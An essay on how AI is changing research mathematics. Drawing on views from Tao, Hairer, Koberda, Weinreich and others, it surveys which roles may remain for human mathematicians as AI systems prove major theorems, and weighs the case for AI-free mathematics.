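Early in 2026 a student asked Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, whether mathematics would lose some of its magic if machines became much better at solving problems. Hairer replied that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'", according to *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Star, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times in February. He had not seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea or concept. *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?* (heise online) adds that he compared the models' attempts at research to those of a weak student, who roughly knows the starting point and the goal but can't find the way between them.

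Lance Fortnow did not disagree, but he warned in *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the state of the art can change quickly. A few months earlier, he would have said that AI had not yet proved a new theorem.

Two months after Hairer's interview appeared, ChatGPT solved Erdős problem 1196 using an approach that specialists had missed. By the end of November, AI had helped settle two Millennium Prize problems. The forecast proved wrong in less than a year if "safe" meant that people would remain better than AI at solving problems.

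Hairer's remark about new concepts is harder to judge. Both teams that used AI on the Navier–Stokes problem relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Quanta Magazine describes as a radical departure from the methods most mathematicians were using. People supplied the new idea in that case, but nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains a new idea.

In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Within weeks, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Tao's view, from an interview early in the year, held up better. He doubted that a fully autonomous, one-shot approach would suit problems like the Riemann hypothesis, but he could imagine "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools" solving one. In November,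 Levent Alpöge and Claude did roughly what Tao had imagined.

These are only a few forecasts, but most of the wrong ones underestimated AI. So anyone planning a career around one of the eight jobs should ask what would be left of that job if AI did it better.

### Choosing questions

Fermat's Last Theorem has almost no direct uses. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University explained its value at a panel in July, published as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). People who worked on it made other discoveries, for instance that numbers in some larger number systems can break into prime-like factors in more than one way. If you allow the square root of −5, then

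6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of these four factors breaks down any further. Mathematicians had to develop new theory to deal with this. A good question leads to discoveries like these, but it is hard to recognize one in advance.

Maryna Viazovska thinks the value of mathematics lies in posing meaningful questions and understanding the answers, according to *From Solvers to Research*. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University finds it hard to imagine anyone but humans guiding the subject. Steven Strogatz, who co-hosted the July panel, expects AI to ask questions people find interesting and considers human taste a refuge "only for the short term".

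AI models can already produce questions in any quantity. Training them to pick good ones is harder because, as Tao points out, an idea's fruitfulness depends partly on what people later do with it. A computer can't score a question the way Lean checks a proof. But people don't get quick feedback on their questions either, so this is a weak reason to expect them to stay better than AI at choosing questions.

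Even if AI chose better questions than people do, people would still have to decide what they wanted to know. Kontorovich says that somebody always pays the electricity bill for a reason. People would therefore remain in charge, but mathematicians would not necessarily remain employed, because the person paying need not be a mathematician. Liam Price, for example, gave problem 1196 to ChatGPT without knowing its history.

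### Building theories

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, argues that people will keep an advantage in inventing concepts. His main example is the equation of degree five. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves such equations using only arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions.

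Galois's theory also separates the equations that have such solutions from those that don't. For example, the fifth root of 2 solves x⁵ − 2 = 0, but nobody can write any solution of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 this way. Klainerman notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, whereas Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

He gives two reasons to doubt that AI can do what Galois did. First, people improve AI by training it toward a target they set, such as predicting the next word, and nobody can write down a target for inventing calculus. Second, models learn from texts that record ideas only after someone has put them into words, so the texts don't show how the ideas arose.

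A model trained only to prove theorems might still invent concepts because they help with proofs. AlphaZero was trained only to win, yet it developed chess ideas that grandmasters could learn from. Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July that AI would propose insightful definitions within a few years. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible because they demoralize young mathematicians, but that effect doesn't make them wrong.

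Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that would give better evidence. It uses a conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan about the product

q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…

Expanding the product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴⋯ gives a sum of powers of q, each multiplied by a whole number. Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the number in front of qᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2), ignoring its sign. For p = 2, the number is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s, using deep theory that other people had developed. Peter Sarnak would give an AI prover the elementary statement but none of the later theory, so it would have to invent something equivalent or find a proof that doesn't need it. Nobody seems to have reported an AI doing this.

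If AI built better theories than people do, students could still learn them, as they now learn Galois's. Mathematicians could also study how AI develops its ideas. Hadari and Koberda propose setting up separate communities of AI systems, with different vocabularies and kinds of memory, to see which concepts each develops. If very different communities all arrived at the idea of a group, that concept would seem less specific to human minds. Hadari and Koberda accept that AI might eventually run these experiments better too, and they do not claim to have found any "domain of exclusive human competence".

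### Directing AI

In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians have always been both the telescope and the astronomer, and that AI is changing this. If AI becomes the telescope, people could still decide where to point it. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) reports Tao's view that the scarce skills will be choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, describes similar work, in which experts can suggest promising questions, reject unproductive directions and repair arguments.

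Tao organized a large project of this kind in 2024. Its participants studied rules for combining two elements of a set to get a third, and worked out which laws about such rules imply which others. For instance, if combining x with anything always gives x, then combining x with itself gives x. The reverse is false. If the rule is to take the larger of two numbers, 1 combined with itself gives 1, but 1 combined with 2 gives 2. Tao listed thousands of laws, which gave 22 million possible implications. More than 50 people, many of them amateurs, settled nearly all of the implications within a couple of months, some with AI and others by hand.

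In his interview early in 2026, Tao said that "hybrid human plus AIs will dominate mathematics for a lot longer", because AI still lacked some of what it would need to replace people. Several of the year's biggest results fit his prediction. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and the Navier–Stokes teams built on a human strategy.

Other results needed much less from people. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture on its own, and most of the results in the October release came from a single prompt. People also had a limited role in the larger projects. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the human role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced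 me near the finish line", as McBurnett reports.

Tao's expectation still holds for the hardest problem solved so far, but probably not for most new theorems. A proper test would compare a model working alone with the same model working with an expert on the same open problems, and nobody seems to have published one. If the expert no longer improved the results, people could still set the budget and decide when to stop. Koberda would not count that as doing mathematics, since he says that intellectual agency is not "a managerial capacity to direct other people or machines".

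### Checking and formalizing

Tao expects professions to develop around giant Lean proofs. Mathematicians would remove parts of a proof to see which are necessary, and look for more elegant versions. AI already writes much of the Lean code and finds errors in ordinary proofs, and Tao expects it to help with this work too.

People will still have to check that a formal statement matches what they meant, since only they know what they meant. But this may not take many people. Experts had vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it, and anyone who proves something about the zeta function can reuse its definitions.

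Few mathematicians seem to want a career checking proofs. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told the July panel that he won't check the supposed AI proofs that strangers email him, because "it's not fun."

### Explaining

At the same panel, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study compared doing mathematics to telling a story, with proofs as part of the grammar. Vakil agreed and said storytelling is what he teaches his graduate students, who are already brilliant when they arrive. If they are right, mathematicians have always been explainers, and AI only makes this more obvious.

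But AI can also explain mathematics, and experts already rely on it to do so. Tao wrote a "digestion" of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture to help people understand it. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Max Weinreich points out that, by Tao's own account, the post reported thoughts that AI had generated while Tao was writing it.

Weinreich compares this to an old chess trick. A novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which guarantees either one win and one loss or two draws. Nobody would give the novice credit for the win. The comparison fits someone who passes on an explanation without understanding it, but it is unfair to Tao, who can judge and correct what a model tells him.

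If AI explained everything better than people do, most readers would go straight to the AI. A colleague who had just learned a proof could still say honestly where they got stuck, and might persuade others that the proof was worth their time. These are good reasons to keep holding seminars, but they won't support many careers. More than half of the early-career mathematicians in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues would rather leave than make digestion their main creative work.

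### Criticizing, as English departments do

In 2025 Mark Kisin of Harvard told Quanta Magazine that mathematics might resemble the humanities in the next 10 to 100 years. He said that people in English departments mostly critique literature rather than write it. Mathematicians might likewise analyse AI proofs closely and teach them in seminars. Less than two years later, AI has produced far more proofs than there are people to analyse them.

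A critic also judges whether a proof deserves attention, which of its ideas matter and whether a better one should replace it. These questions often have no final answer. Vakil described mathematicians arguing over coffee about whether a theorem is interesting, and Kontorovich said that he had changed his mind about results after learning more. A model could contribute to these arguments, perhaps better than any person, without settling them. Improvements in AI would therefore be less likely to displace human critics than human checkers. However, critics, like hiring committees, may favour people who share their taste.

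Kisin's comparison works less well for training. A critic can understand novels without having written one, but many mathematicians doubt that they could understand proofs without having found some themselves. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta Magazine that his understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty" and not from the bigger picture. If that is true of most people, a department that trains mathematicians to be critics would still have to teach them to prove theorems.

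### Teaching

Many mathematics students will never become research mathematicians, just as many English students will never become critics. Vakil said that mathematics is one of the biggest majors at Stanford, mostly because students find its habits of mind useful. Barak expects teaching to matter as much as ever, because people need a good education to keep control of their future.

AI already does some of the work of teaching. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) describes using it to prepare teaching notes and proofread midterm exams. AI tutors have also raised students' scores in several trials.

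AI tutors have had less success in getting students to make an effort. The pupils in Tennessee could reach an AI tutor with one click but mostly didn't. Kontorovich tells his students about three ways to use a forklift truck. You can load a lorry with it, move pallets to learn how to drive it, or take it to the gym to lift the weights. Only the last is a misuse, and a student who gives exercises to AI is doing much the same thing.

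Students may work harder for a person who knows them and has done the exercises too, even if an excellent AI teacher might tell the same stories. Teaching is probably the most secure of the practical jobs, though it requires knowing mathematics well, not necessarily doing research.

### Keeping the tradition alive

Koberda does not look for areas of mathematics that AI can't enter. He asks which human abilities would be worth passing on even if AI entered all of them. With Asaf Hadari, he tests his answer on an extreme case, which they call the "solved axiom". They suppose that the frontier of research has moved permanently beyond human mathematicians, even with AI to help them. Hadari and Koberda then argue as follows:

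1. Institutions should help people to flourish, which includes using their capacity for thought and judgment.
2. Taking part in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, even if someone else already knows the answer.
3. People alive now have a duty to preserve this opportunity for future generations.
4. Each generation has to train the next through something like an apprenticeship, so the present one should not let that training disappear.

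They call this duty intergenerational epistemic stewardship. They also justify it on practical grounds, arguing that nobody could count on AI to restore the tradition once it was gone. Koberda similarly thinks it would be reckless to dismantle universities' apprenticeship system on the assumption that people could easily rebuild it.

Someone who doesn't accept the moral premises has no reason to accept the conclusion, and Hadari and Koberda know of no way to prove, without such premises, that human self-government is valuable. Their argument would also protect any other demanding tradition, such as composing Latin verse. They could accept that, since they ask only that people who want to take part have a real chance to. They don't insist on keeping today's journals, departments or career rewards, so their argument doesn't justify the present number of academic posts.

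Venkatesh said at the July panel that when he arrived at graduate school, he met people who were much better at mathematics than he was, and decided he was happy to spend his life on it without being the best. That attitude is attractive, but he also had a career ahead of him, whereas a student today might share it and still need someone to pay for the work.

No new AI result can refute this defence, so it is safer than any claim that people will stay ahead of AI. It gives a reason for people to keep doing mathematics, but it doesn't show how to fund their work.

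### The case for refusing AI

Weinreich, a mathematician at Baruch College in New York, thinks the best way to protect human mathematics is to keep AI out of it entirely. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, which Weinreich drafted in late July 2026, argues for "total opposition". It begins with an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who had finished a paper but not yet released it. Cheng gave the project to an AI system called Danus, which wrote an equivalent proof without seeing the paper.

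Weinreich gives several reasons for refusing:

- **Understanding:** mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it up, so a paper that AI writes leaves them without that understanding.
- **Reading:** people already can't keep up with good papers, and few will want to referee thousands of artificial ones.
- **Jobs:** it is hard to see why a university should pay a person to type prompts.
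- **Danger:** AI companies are trying to automate AI research and could lose control of the result. Mathematicians who work with them help to advertise a dangerous technology, and the public may hold them responsible after a disaster.

Weinreich also rejects the assumption that mathematicians must use AI to keep up. Mathematicians decide what their field rewards, so they could change those rewards. Departments could reserve some posts for mathematicians who don't use AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. Journals could let anyone who shows that they understand a paper as well as its author become its co-owner, even years after publication.

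About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich in the six weeks after the essay began to circulate. Their response led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which more than 100 people launched on 9 September. It had about 700 members later that month.

Reserving posts for mathematicians who don't use AI would address a real problem. Some early-career mathematicians would prefer not to use AI but fear losing out to people who do, and none of them can solve this alone. However, a department would need a way to tell who had followed the rule. An interview can show that a candidate understands a proof, but not that they found it without AI.

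Barak also asks whether an AI-free paper may cite results that used AI. Suppose a mathematician who refuses to use AI proves a theorem that depends on the Riemann hypothesis. If the rule forbids citing Claude's proof of the hypothesis, the theorem must still begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", although everyone knows that it is. If the rule allows the citation, the paper depends on AI, and so does every later paper that uses the theorem. The simplest solution is for "AI-free" to describe only what the author did. Weinreich suggests that mathematicians work out what "AI vegetarian" and "AI vegan" should mean.

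Barak also argues that an AI-free academic field isn't viable, because anyone who cares about applications can't ignore what AI discovers. This is a strong objection to opposing AI entirely, but a much weaker one to reserving some posts for mathematicians who work without it, since a department could reserve two posts out of forty and let everyone else use AI. Weinreich hopes that, with such measures, human mathematicians "may at least persist as a minority".

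Others defend AI-free work as a personal choice. Koberda thinks mathematicians should be free to use AI extensively, sparingly or not at all. Venkatesh said at the panel that mathematics has always made room for independent-minded people, and that these may now include people who refuse AI. Vakil tells graduate students that they don't currently need AI but shouldn't be afraid of it.

AI affects even mathematicians who refuse to use it. Hadari and Koberda point out that readers of a genuinely AI-free paper may wonder whether AI could have done the work better and whether writing it by hand was a good use of time and money. Tenured professors can ignore these questions, but postdocs have to answer them at their next job interview, and so far no department seems to have reserved a post for someone who works without AI.
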